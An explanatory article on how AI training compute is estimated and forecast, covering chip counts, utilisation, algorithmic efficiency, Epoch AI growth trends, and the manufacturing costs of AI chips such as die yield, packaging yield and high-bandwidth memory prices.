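# How AI training compute can keep growing without smaller transistors: yields, interconnect, utilisation, algorithms and spending

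## What sets the size of a training run

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train one AI model. The unit is the FLOP, one operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. The totals are so large that people write them in powers of ten, so 2e25 FLOP means a 2 followed by 25 zeros. During training, computers repeatedly run the model on examples, measure its errors and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. More compute allows more parameters, more examples or both. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation by the research institute Epoch AI, starts from the claim that few other quantities predict AI progress as well as compute adjusted for better software.

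Large models are trained on AI chips, processors for matrix arithmetic such as NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. A single A100, NVIDIA's leading AI chip of 2020, would need almost 6,000 years to train GPT-4, so developers connect thousands of chips into a cluster. Each chip does a share of the calculation and exchanges results with the others. Cluster capacity is often measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one NVIDIA H100, about 1e15 FLOP per second (FLOP/s) in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

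Chips compute with transistors, which are microscopic electrical switches. Transistor scaling means making them smaller so that more fit on each square millimetre. Its pace is known as Moore's law, after Intel's Gordon Moore, whose rule of thumb is that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Training compute has long grown much faster than that. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* found that it had grown 10-billion-fold since 2010, whereas doubling every two years gives only 64-fold growth in 12 years. Most of the growth must therefore have come from something other than smaller transistors, and anyone forecasting training compute has to identify that source.

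### Chips, speed, utilisation and time

Four quantities fix the compute of a run:

C = N × P × U × T

The compute used in a training run, in FLOP, is N × P × U × T, where N is the number of chips, P is the peak FLOP/s of each chip, U is the utilisation (the fraction of that peak achieved) and T is the length of the run in seconds. The equation is true by definition. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* recommends it for runs whose developers report their hardware and schedule but no FLOP total.

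P comes from the manufacturer's datasheet, which lists several peaks that are easy to confuse. A chip has a different peak for each number format, meaning the number of bits used to store each number. Datasheets also give a higher figure that assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros and does not apply to ordinary training. An operation counts as one FLOP in any format, so switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers raises P even though each operation is less precise.

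U is the share of that peak spent on useful training arithmetic. It stays well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory, results have to cross the network between chips, and not every calculation divides evenly among a chip's cores. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its model database, gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. It also works through a small example, OpenAI's ImageGPT, which took about 2,500 chip-days on NVIDIA's V100. Multiplying those chip-days by 86,400 seconds per day, a peak of 1.25e14 FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 30% gives 8.1e21 FLOP.

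GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, makes a better baseline, and the usual estimate for it is about 2e25 FLOP. Take 24,000 A100s, each with a 16-bit peak of 3.12e14 FLOP/s (3.1e14 in round figures), at 35% utilisation:

- Peak of the whole cluster: 24,000 × 3.12e14 = 7.49e18 FLOP/s
- Useful rate: 7.49e18 × 0.35 = 2.62e18 FLOP/s
- Time needed: 2e25 ÷ 2.62e18 = 7.6 million seconds, or about 88 days

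OpenAI has published none of these inputs. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry, estimates that about 20,000 A100s ran for 90 to 100 days and performed 2.15e25 FLOP in total, which implies a utilisation of 40–44%. The totals nearly agree because the estimate with the larger cluster also has the lower utilisation. Mixing inputs from different estimates can therefore give a misleading total. For example, 24,000 chips at 42% utilisation for 95 days would give 2.6e25 FLOP, about a fifth more than SemiAnalysis's total.

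Training compute can also be estimated by counting operations instead of starting from the hardware. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token, a token being a word or piece of a word. The web page *GPT 4* reproduces an unconfirmed leak that the model uses about 280 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 13 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 2.8e11 × 1.3e13 = 2.2e25 FLOP. This agrees with the hardware-based estimate, but the two are probably not independent, since a handful of leaks may lie behind all of these accounts. Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as its example of a "Speculative" estimate, a grade that allows an error of a factor of 31 in either direction. The upper end of that range seems far too high, because the cluster above would have needed more than seven years to perform 31 times the compute.

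### The same run in dollars

Forecasters often know more about budgets than about chips, and for them a second form is handier:

C = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar

The money form is equivalent to the physical identity. A developer who pays by the chip-hour spends the hourly price per chip times the number of chips times the hours they run. Each dollar buys the useful FLOP one chip performs in an hour, divided by that hourly price. Multiplying total spending by useful FLOP per dollar cancels the price and leaves N × P × U × T.

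*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) puts the hardware and energy cost of GPT-4's final run at $40 million. The run above used 24,000 chips for 88 days, or about 51 million chip-hours, so each chip-hour cost roughly $0.79. At 35% utilisation, an A100 does 3.9e17 useful FLOP in an hour, or about 5e17 per dollar. Multiplying by $40 million gives back the run's total of 2e25 FLOP.

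Spending on chip-hours already depends on both the number of chips and the length of the run. A forecaster who projects growth in this spending and then multiplies by the growth in run length counts run length twice. If run length grows 1.2-fold a year, a rate Cottier and colleagues use, the mistake inflates a five-year projection by a factor of 2.5.

The $40 million is an amortised cost, the share of the cluster's price assigned to this run in proportion to the chip-hours it used. Cottier and colleagues estimate that buying the cluster outright cost about $800 million. A purchase budget determines N but not T, because the chips remain available for other work afterwards, so a forecast based on purchase budgets must also account for run length. Their estimates based on cloud rental prices were about twice the amortised costs on average. A forecast can use any of the three measures if it calculates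 FLOP per dollar with the same one.

### Effective compute

Developers also find methods that reach the same result with less arithmetic. Effective compute is training compute with a credit for this:

Effective compute = C × A

Here A is the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date, at which A equals 1. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), if efficiency triples each year, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 needs only about 1,000 two years later. In *GATE*'s terms, one real FLOP is worth A "effective FLOP". Unlike better hardware, a better algorithm gets more out of every chip a developer already owns.

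Training compute, C, is a physical quantity that can in principle be measured directly, but algorithmic efficiency, A, compares two methods at equal performance, so it depends on the chosen measure of performance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on compute in AI regulation, gives this as a reason why effective compute, C × A, is harder to measure than training compute. The efficiency gain may also depend on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines it as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. If f grows with C, an innovation that saves little on a small run can save a great deal on a large one, and no single A is right for all sizes. A measured A can then appear to rise over the years simply because runs got bigger. C × A is a useful shorthand as long as the forecaster states the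 scale at which A was measured.

### Why growth rates multiply

Because C is a product, the growth factors of its parts multiply. Suppose that in one year the number of chips doubles, peak speed per chip grows 1.5-fold, utilisation stays the same and runs get 1.2 times longer. Compute then grows 2 × 1.5 × 1 × 1.2 = 3.6-fold. Adding the percentage increases (100 + 50 + 20) would wrongly give a 170% increase, or 2.7-fold growth. Over five years at these rates, compute grows about 600-fold, but adding the percentages each year would give only about 140-fold.

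Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. In powers of ten, the same year's growth is 0.30 + 0.18 + 0 + 0.08 = 0.56, and ten to the power 0.56 is again 3.6. Forecasters like these units, which they call orders of magnitude, because they let each factor's contribution be expressed as a share of the total. Here the extra chips account for a bit over half of the growth. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) applies the same rule to parameters and data. Compute is proportional to parameters times data, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data. A factor that hardly changes adds almost nothing, which is one reason Epoch AI left utilisation out when it broke down the historical growth of compute.

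### What smaller transistors contribute

| Factor | GPT-4, roughly | Does it depend on transistor scaling? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips (N) | 24,000 | No; it depends on money, factories and power |
| Peak speed per chip (P) | 3.12e14 FLOP/s | In part |
| Utilisation (U) | 35% | No |
| Time (T) | 88 days | No |
| Price per chip-hour | $0.79 | In part |
| Algorithmic gain (A) | 1, if GPT-4 is the reference | No |

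Smaller transistors raise P because more of them fit on a chip and can work at once, but lower-precision number formats and circuits dedicated to matrix multiplication also raise it. In Epoch AI's table, the chips in 2021 AI papers have an average peak of 6.5e13 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic and 3.7e14 in 16-bit, more than five times as high. In Cottier and colleagues' data, AI chips made up only 44% of the amortised hardware and energy cost on average. The rest went on other server parts, networking and electricity, which smaller transistors affect less directly or not at all.

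The pessimistic argument is that AI scaling will stop when transistors stop shrinking. *How Hardware Affects AI Progress*, published in the magazine Asterisk in 2023, sets it out in full, starting from the same identity. Runs already last months, so T has little room to grow, and utilisation has a ceiling. That leaves the speed and number of chips. Speed has come largely from smaller transistors, which face two barriers near 2030. Heat begins to flip switches at random once their gates shrink to 4–5 nanometres, and the light that prints circuits cannot resolve much finer detail. If chips then stop getting faster, further growth requires far more of them, at far higher cost.

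Asterisk argued that a company could not simply buy more chips, because memory would hold them back. Over twenty years, arithmetic had sped up 90,000-fold, while the rate at which memory delivers data had grown only 30-fold. Asterisk estimated that training compute could grow only threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040 without more than doubling the time lost to memory.

Grok-3 is already a counterexample to this last step. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 4.6e26 FLOP to train the model, which was released in February 2025. That is about 22 times its estimate for GPT-4. The step wrongly applies a limit on one chip to a whole cluster. Each added chip has its own memory and its own connection to that memory, so the cluster's total memory bandwidth grows along with its arithmetic capacity. Moving data between chips does get harder as the number of chips rises, but that is a different limit with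 different remedies.

If transistors stopped shrinking, training runs would grow more slowly and money would run short sooner, but that alone would not stop the growth. In Epoch AI's current figures, training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. The product is 5.2, close to the fivefold annual growth in compute that Epoch reports, although the figures cover different periods. If performance per dollar stopped improving entirely, which would be a much harsher change than the end of transistor scaling, compute would still grow 3.5-fold a year for as long as spending did. Spending could not grow at that rate for very long, because five years of it would turn a $100 million run into one of more than $50 billion.

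Versions of the argument keep appearing, including one by the chip-efficiency researcher Tim Dettmers in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025). He debated Dan Fu of Together AI on the MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026). Dettmers argued that physical limits, such as the time and energy needed to move data between memory and processor, constrain progress. Fu replied that developers still leave a great deal of performance unused. In terms of the identity, they disagree largely over whether higher U can make up for slower growth in P. How fast N will grow is a separate question.

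### From the identity to a forecast

Regulators who set a compute threshold, such as the 1e25 FLOP line in the EU's AI Act, need these forecasts to know how many models will cross it. Epoch AI, extrapolating current trends, expects around 30 notable models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Inspectors enforcing a future AI treaty would also care about A, because better algorithms let smaller clusters reach the same capability while staying under a fixed limit. The equations give only the compute that the chips can deliver, so they don't show whether a run of that size is worth doing or whether there is enough data for it.

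A forecaster starts with a recent run or cluster whose N, P, U and T are known fairly well, and with the rate at which each has been growing. The forecaster then examines each factor, from the cost of making a chip through to algorithms, to judge how long its growth can continue and what would end it. Next, the factors are multiplied together again, in either the physical or the money form, without mixing the two. Finally, the forecaster checks the result against projections old enough to have come true or failed.

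## How fast each factor has grown so far

A forecast of training compute needs a starting run, the date of that run and a growth rate for each factor. Analysts estimate most of the growth rates by plotting the logarithm of a quantity, such as the number of chips, against the release dates of many models and fitting a straight line. Steady exponential growth looks straight on such a plot, and the slope converts into a yearly multiple.

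### Chips, duration and speed since 2018

Epoch AI fitted such lines to three of the four factors in C = N × P × U × T, namely the number of chips, their peak speed and the length of the run. It used 63 models from 2018 or later that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. It excluded models that developers had fine-tuned from an existing one, because these are poor evidence of how fast full training runs grow.

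A chip's peak speed depends on the number format, which developers often don't report. When the format was missing, Epoch assumed 16-bit arithmetic on the chip's matrix circuits if it had them, then ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, and 32-bit only if neither was available. To test how much the results depended on which models were in the data, Epoch refitted the lines to each of 500 random resamples of the models (bootstrapping).

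| Quantity | Median growth per year | 10th–90th percentile | Log (base 10) of median | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips (N) | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91 | 0.228 | 41% |
| Length of run (T) | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71 | 0.185 | 33% |
| Peak speed per chip (P) | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48 | 0.149 | 27% |
| The three multiplied | 3.65× | | 0.562 | |
| Training compute, fitted directly | 4.17× | 3.74–4.62 | 0.620 | |

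Each share is the factor's logarithm divided by the sum of the three logarithms. For example, the share for the number of chips is 0.228 ÷ 0.562, or 41%. The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. Faster chips account for only about a quarter of the growth, and smaller transistors for part of that.

More chips were probably the largest contributor, but the ranges for chips and run length overlap, so longer runs may have mattered just as much. When Epoch looked only at the five largest models at any time instead of the ten largest, the contribution from chips rose to 48%.

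The three medians multiply to 3.65, less than the 4.17 that Epoch found by fitting compute directly. Over six years, that gap compounds to a factor of 2.2. Epoch attributes it to missing data. Some developers report how many chips they used but not for how long, so each trend is fitted to a different set of models. Among models with all three figures, the product grew 4.27-fold a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from 4.17. However, Epoch estimates some models' compute from their chips and training time, so this agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if the figures were independent.

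A smooth line may also describe chip speed poorly, since speed jumps whenever developers move to a new generation. Epoch tried a step-shaped fit and found no significant difference in the overall growth rate. The starting year matters more, as starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the estimated growth in chip speed from 1.4-fold to 1.6-fold a year, probably because the earlier start captures more of the one-time switch to 16-bit matrix circuits.

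The table doesn't include utilisation, which Epoch left out because the effect was small and only 22 of the models had an estimate. Among those models, utilisation rose about 1.1-fold a year (90% confidence interval 1.0 to 1.2), which taken at face value would account for 7% of the growth in compute. This trend can't continue for long, because at that rate utilisation would go from 40% to over 100% within ten years.

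### Growth of the largest machines

A second way to measure growth is to look at the machines instead of the models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) presents data on about 500 AI supercomputers, defined as systems on a single campus with at least 1% of the performance of the leading one. It fits trends to the 57 that ranked in the world's top ten when they began operating, between January 2019 and March 2025. Their peak 16-bit performance grew 2.5-fold a year, as the number of chips and the speed per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year.

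Hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year and power 2.0-fold. Both grew faster than the number of chips, so each chip, with its share of the servers and networking, cost about 20% more every year and drew about 20% more power. Speed per chip rose even faster, so performance per dollar improved 1.36-fold a year and performance per watt 1.34-fold.

At first sight, growth of 2.5-fold a year is hard to square with Epoch's 4.17, but the two figures measure different things. The supercomputer figure is a speed, in FLOP/s, whereas training compute is a total, which also grows when runs last longer. The supercomputer sample also includes government and university machines, whose performance grew only 1.9-fold a year, although companies train nearly all of the largest models. Finally, a 16-bit measure leaves out whatever developers gained by moving to 8-bit arithmetic. The figures in Pilz and colleagues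 make it possible to adjust for each difference in turn:

- All leading machines, in 16-bit arithmetic: 2.5-fold a year
- Company machines only, in 16-bit arithmetic: 2.7-fold
- Company machines only, each in its fastest format: 3.0-fold
- The same, with runs getting 1.4 times longer each year: 3.0 × 1.4 = 4.2-fold

The match with 4.17 is partly luck, because it depends on using 1.4 for growth in run length. Epoch AI also found 1.4 in a sample of 38 large language models released since 2020, but its decomposition has 1.53, which would give 4.6 instead. Counting each machine in its fastest format also credits some early machines with 8-bit speed that developers weren't yet using for training. Still, the adjustments are large enough to explain the gap, and the two studies are fairly close on the individual factors. For company machines in 16-bit arithmetic, the number of chips grew 1.8-fold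 and speed per chip 1.5-fold, against 1.69 and 1.41 in Epoch's decomposition.

Pilz and colleagues also compared the largest training runs with the largest company machines. They estimated the peak performance each run needed by dividing its compute by its duration and an assumed utilisation of 40%. This requirement grew 3.4-fold a year, compared with 3.0-fold for the performance of the largest company machines, and the difference was not statistically significant. The largest machines consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest runs needed, so the size of a company's biggest cluster is a poor guide to the size of its biggest run.

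Pilz and colleagues estimate that their machine data cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, including none of Apple's capacity and less than 4% of Google's TPUs. They could find a machine that might have done the work for only about half of the 25 largest training runs. Their cost figures are rough, and the figure for any one machine has a 90% chance of being within a factor of three of the true cost.

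The growth rate among record-holding machines depends heavily on the starting point. In March 2025, the leading machine was Colossus, built in Memphis by xAI (now SpaceXAI). It had over 50 times the performance of Summit, the US government machine that led in 2019. That is growth of only 1.9-fold a year, because Summit was far ahead of its time. Epoch AI instead counts from the launch of Colossus in August 2024 and finds that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Growth may really have accelerated, but two years of record-holders are weak evidence of that.

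### The latest readings

Epoch's decomposition predates the models of 2026. Its dashboard, which it updated on 5 November 2026, has more recent figures:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× | Since 2020 |
| Cost of training | 3.5× | Not stated |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | Since 2023 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× | Since 2024 |

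The fivefold growth in training compute has a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. It is higher than the 4.17 above mainly because the dashboard tracks the five largest language models since 2020, while the decomposition covers frontier models of every kind since 2018. The fivefold figure is therefore the better one for forecasting language models.

The 49% annual gain in performance per dollar is an average over two different periods. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. A growth rate measured over only one of these periods would be either close to zero or much higher than 49% a year.

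The cost and performance-per-dollar rates multiply to about 5.2, which agrees with the measured growth in compute. This is not a strict test, because the slower performance-per-dollar rate of 1.35 that Epoch used in its study of run lengths would give 4.7, which is also within the range of 4 to 6. The 1.49 rate also describes chips at the time of purchase, whereas training runs often use chips that are a year or two old.

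The last row covers chips for all buyers and purposes, including running finished models for customers. It measures new capacity, not the total installed. Growth was much faster in 2023, at about sixfold, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown since then, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin. Because the supply of chips is growing more slowly than the largest training runs, those runs need a rising share of it, which cannot continue forever.

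### The largest known run

The largest training run with a public estimate is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5e26 FLOP, only slightly more than its estimate of 4.6e26 for Grok-3, which came out in February 2025.

Fivefold annual growth from GPT-4, at 2e25 FLOP in March 2023, gives 4.4e26 FLOP by February 2025, which is close to the estimate for Grok-3. The same growth rate gives 7e27 by November 2026, about 15 times the estimate for Grok 4. Either growth has slowed or companies have done much larger training runs whose compute outsiders haven't been able to estimate. There isn't enough public evidence to tell which, and both are probably partly true.

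Epoch's summary may also be out of date. The page that lists Grok 4 as the largest training run also lists a site with 700,000 H100-equivalents as the largest data centre, but that site has less than half the capacity of Colossus 2.

Evidence on the training compute of closed models was already weak in 2025. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI infers training compute from benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It doesn't use the method for reasoning models, which do extra computation while answering and so may score higher than their training compute would suggest. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore appear on its list of models above 1e25 FLOP without a figure. Claude Opus 4 is listed at 1.5e26 FLOP, with a plausible range of 5e25 to 2e26.

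Even less is known about the training compute of 2026 models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November test of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which then led Epoch's capabilities index. If Grok 4 is still the largest known run, Epoch has no estimate above 5e26 FLOP for either model.

Hardware capacity gives a rough upper bound on the largest training run. The 1.5 million H100-equivalents of Colossus 2 have a peak of about 1.5e21 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so at 40% utilisation they could perform 4.7e27 FLOP in 90 days. If the largest run needed only a tenth of the largest machine, as Pilz and colleagues found for earlier years, it would use about 5e26 FLOP, the same as Grok 4. Companies sometimes commit much more. At the same utilisation, Grok-3 would have kept all 200,000 chips of the original Colossus busy for about 67 days. A run of several times 1e27 FLOP in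 late 2026 is therefore physically plausible, but this is a guess based on capacity.

A forecaster who wants a documented starting point should take the largest known training run, 5e26 FLOP in July 2025, and apply growth from that date. At fivefold annual growth, treating that run as the state of the art in November 2026 would make every later projection about 8.5 times too low.

### Errors that spoil a baseline

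It is easy to mix number formats by mistake when comparing chips' peak speeds. In 16-bit arithmetic, the H100's peak is about eight times the V100's. The H100's 8-bit peak is double its 16-bit peak, so comparing it with the V100's 16-bit peak gives an increase of about sixteen times. Developers who train in 8 bits do get the extra doubling, but they can repeat such a change of format only a few times.

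The same mistake can happen with growth rates. In the data of Pilz and colleagues, total performance grows about 2.5-fold a year whether they count 16-bit speed or each machine's fastest format. On the first measure, the number of chips and the speed per chip each grow 1.6-fold a year. On the second, the number of chips grows 1.46-fold and the speed per chip 1.77-fold, partly because different machines make the top ten. Combining the 1.6 for chips from the first measure with the 1.77 for speed from the second would give 2.8-fold growth, which is too high on either measure. After five years the projection would be about 70% too high.

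The choice of models can distort growth estimates even more. In an analysis of data up to May 2024, Epoch AI found that the compute of notable language models had grown 9.5-fold a year since 2017, but that of the ten largest had grown only about fivefold a year since mid-2020. Language models had started small and were catching up with the rest of AI. Once they reached the frontier, they could grow only as fast as it did. Over five years, 9.5-fold annual growth multiplies compute by about 77,000, compared with about 3,000 at the slower rate.

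The growth estimate can also depend on one or two models. Epoch estimated that training compute for frontier models of all kinds had grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, but it excluded AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems from DeepMind that used most of their compute on simulated games. Including both lowers the rate to 3.3-fold. Excluding them is a judgement call, but a reasonable one for forecasting language models, because they were very large for their time and worked quite differently.

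Epoch checked its preferred range of four- to fivefold growth a year by projecting from GPT-3, at 3e23 FLOP in May 2020, to the release of GPT-4. The projection gives 1e25 to 3e25 FLOP, which includes Epoch's estimate of 2e25 for GPT-4. This test is easier to pass because the data behind the range include GPT-4. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch would have found growth of 3.2 to 6.9 times a year, depending on the sample, which would have put GPT-4 between about 8e24 and 7e25 FLOP.

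Peak performance is also easy to confuse with achieved performance, since supercomputer announcements give the peak. At 40% utilisation, multiplying peak performance by time overstates a run's compute by a factor of 2.5. Overstating both ends of a trend by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. But if the first point is a real training run and the second, two years later, is a machine's peak, the error multiplies the estimated annual growth by 1.6.

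Comparing peak performance, even consistently, can mislead when the type of chip changes. Pilz and colleagues cite SemiAnalysis's assessment that the software for AMD's MI300X made it less useful than the H100 for large-scale training, despite its higher theoretical peak. Slow networking can have a similar effect, although they note that an owner can usually upgrade it for 10–20% of the machine's cost.

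## What an AI chip costs to make, from wafer yield to memory

An AI chip begins as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across. The manufacturer, usually TSMC of Taiwan, prints the same circuit on the wafer dozens of times and cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies. NVIDIA's B200, a chip of the Blackwell generation, has two logic dies, which do the arithmetic. Each measures about 800 mm², close to the largest area a printing machine can expose at once. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside them. HBM is a fast kind of DRAM, which ordinary computers use as working memory. TSMC joins the dies and the memory into one package using a process called CoWoS. The package is then tested and mounted on a circuit board with its power supply.

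Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks the cost down as follows:

| Part of a B200 | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory, 192 GB | $2,900 | 45% |
| Packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Dies and memory lost in failed packages | $1,000 | 16% |
| Two logic dies | $900 | 14% |
| Circuit board, power delivery, assembly and testing | $500 | 8% |

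The last row is the total minus the other four rows. It includes testing, for which Epoch AI gives no separate figure. The investment bank Raymond James estimated a similar total of about $6,000, according to Tom's Hardware, and about $3,100 for the older H100. These estimates cover only manufacturing, a small part of the B200's reported selling price of $30,000–40,000.

The logic dies, the part that smaller transistors improve most directly, account for about a seventh of the cost of making an AI chip, while memory costs three times as much as the logic dies.

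### How many dies work

A speck of dust or a printing flaw can ruin a die. Yield is the share of dies that work, and the simplest formula for it is the Poisson model:

Y = exp(−A × D)

Here A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D is the defect density, the average number of defects per square centimetre. The model assumes that defects land at random and that one defect ruins a die. If the die is divided into n tiny squares, each has a chance of A × D ÷ n of containing a defect. The chance that no square has a defect is (1 − A × D ÷ n) to the power n, which approaches exp(−A × D) as n grows. Because area is in the exponent, doubling the area of a die squares its yield. If 67% of small dies work, only 45% of dies twice as large will.

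For its B200 estimate, Epoch AI assumes a wafer price of $17,000 and a die yield between 40% and 70%, most likely 60%. A wafer has enough area for 88 dies of 800 mm², but rectangles fit badly on a disc, so only about 62 are complete. Each therefore costs $274 before any losses. TSMC does not publish the defect density for this chip, but the Poisson model gives the density that would produce each yield:

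| Defects per cm² | Yield of an 8 cm² die | Good dies per wafer | Cost per good die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.115 | 40% | 25 | $685 |
| 0.10 | 45% | 28 | $610 |
| 0.064 | 60% | 37 | $457 |
| 0.05 | 67% | 42 | $409 |
| 0.045 | 70% | 43 | $392 |

At a 60% yield, two good dies cost $914, close to the $900 in the breakdown. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents a larger dataset on chip components, gives a median price of $18,500 for the same class of wafer, which would add only about $80 to the cost of the two dies.

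The Poisson model is somewhat too pessimistic for large dies because real defects cluster, so several may hit one die and miss its neighbours. The negative binomial model is the usual refinement. It gives yield as Y = (1 + A × D ÷ α) to the power −α, where a low α means strong clustering and a very high α approaches the Poisson result. With α at 3 and 0.1 defects per cm², an 8 cm² die yields 49%, compared with 45% under the Poisson model, and a 16 cm² die yields 28%, compared with 20%.

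Halving the defect density from 0.1 to 0.05 gives 49% more good dies from the same wafers. The B200's two dies become $400 cheaper, and failed packages waste about $100 less silicon, so its production cost falls by around 8%. That saving is only 1–2% of what a customer pays, so better yields should increase the number of chips a factory can ship much more than they lower the price.

Even the gain in output depends on wafers being the scarce input, and for AI chips they have not been. According to Epoch AI, NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon together used about 10% of TSMC's advanced logic capacity in 2025, but 87% of its CoWoS packaging capacity and 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A company that needs more logic dies can outbid phone makers for wafers, but there are few buyers outside AI to outbid for HBM.

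### Designing around defects

A die with a defect can still be usable if the designer has planned for it. AI chips suit this approach because they consist largely of identical cores. NVIDIA's full H100 design has 144 large cores, but the main version uses only 132, so NVIDIA can sell a die with up to 12 broken cores at full specification. A cheaper version needs only 114, which lets NVIDIA sell dies that would otherwise be scrap.

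Suppose that repairable cores cover half of an 8 cm² die. At 0.1 defects per cm², a die has an average of 0.4 defects in its cores, and almost never more than 12. Only defects in the other half matter, so the yield rises from 45% to 67%, the same increase as from halving the defect density. A forecaster who puts a factory's true defect density and the full die area into the Poisson formula will therefore underestimate the yield of a chip with spare cores. For the same reason, the densities in the table above are lower bounds on the real ones.

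Splitting a chip into several dies also saves silicon. A single 16 cm² die would be too large to print, and even if a machine could print it, only 20% of such dies would work at 0.1 defects per cm², or about six per wafer. Two 8 cm² dies have the same total area, but the manufacturer can test them before joining them and pair up the good ones, so a wafer supplies 14 pairs. However, joining the dies requires a more complicated package.

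Cerebras, an American chip company, instead turns nearly the whole wafer into one chip of 46,225 mm². At the same defect density, each chip would have about 46 defects, and without redundancy practically none would work. Cerebras prints about 970,000 very small cores, uses 900,000 of them and routes data around the broken ones. A defect therefore disables only a tiny fraction of a square millimetre, whereas on an H100 it disables a core of several square millimetres.

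### Packages and the Blackwell fault

A package works only if every attachment in it succeeds, so the success rates multiply. A B200 has two logic dies and eight memory stacks. If each of the ten is attached correctly 99% of the time, 90% of packages work. That share falls to 82% if the success rate is 98%, and to 60% if it is 95%. This calculation excludes the yield of the logic dies because TSMC tests them before packaging, and including it would count the same losses twice.

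Packaging failures are expensive because they come late, when nobody can recover the dies or memory already in the package. Each failure wastes about $3,800 of good parts. Epoch AI assumes that between 65% and 95% of B200 packages work. It estimates the loss at $1,000 per working chip, with a range of $420 to $1,700. The central estimate implies that about 79% of packages work.

Much of the uncertainty comes from a packaging fault in 2024. The preceding Hopper generation, which includes the H100, uses a version of the process called CoWoS-S, in which all the parts sit on one sheet of silicon. Epoch AI estimates the yield of CoWoS-S at 95–99%. Blackwell's package was too large for a single sheet, so NVIDIA moved to CoWoS-L, in which small silicon bridges carry the signals between neighbouring parts. Early yields were poor. SemiAnalysis reported at the time that the package warped because its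 materials expanded by different amounts when heated.

In August 2024 NVIDIA told investors that it had changed a mask, one of the stencils through which light prints the circuit, to raise the yield. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, later said the flaw was entirely NVIDIA's fault. The chips worked, but too few survived production. According to Epoch AI, the fix came in late 2024 and yields improved through 2025 but remained below those of CoWoS-S.

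Packaging yield affects cost much more than die yield does. Raising it from 65% to 95%, the bottom and top of Epoch's range, would cut the production cost of a B200 by about $1,800, or a quarter. It would also produce 46% more chips from the same memory and packaging lines, the inputs that have been scarce.

### The price of memory in 2026

Memory's share of spending on AI chip components was already growing before memory prices jumped. Epoch AI finds that, across the AI chips of NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon, HBM rose from 52% of component spending in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15% and logic dies stayed at 13–14%. HBM's share rose mainly because newer chips carry more of it. An H100 has 80 GB, a B200 has 192 GB and its successor, the B300, has 288 GB.

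HBM also uses almost three times as much wafer per bit as ordinary DRAM, based on estimates in TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026). The Taiwanese market research firm expects HBM to take up 22% of the wafers at the three big DRAM makers by the end of 2026 but supply only 9% of the bits. When AI companies order more HBM, other memory therefore becomes scarcer.

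The price rise reached HBM late. NVIDIA opened negotiations for 2026 in May 2025, and TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025) reports that the early prices were significantly lower because buyers still had more bargaining power. Contract prices for ordinary server DRAM then rose 64% in the second half of 2025, and TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) expects a further rise of about 270% in 2026. Together, these increases would multiply the price by about six in eighteen months. HBM makers set their prices once a year, so they missed most of this rise. By early 2026 a wafer of server DRAM brought in more revenue than a wafer of HBM, which gave manufacturers a reason to make less HBM unless its price went up.

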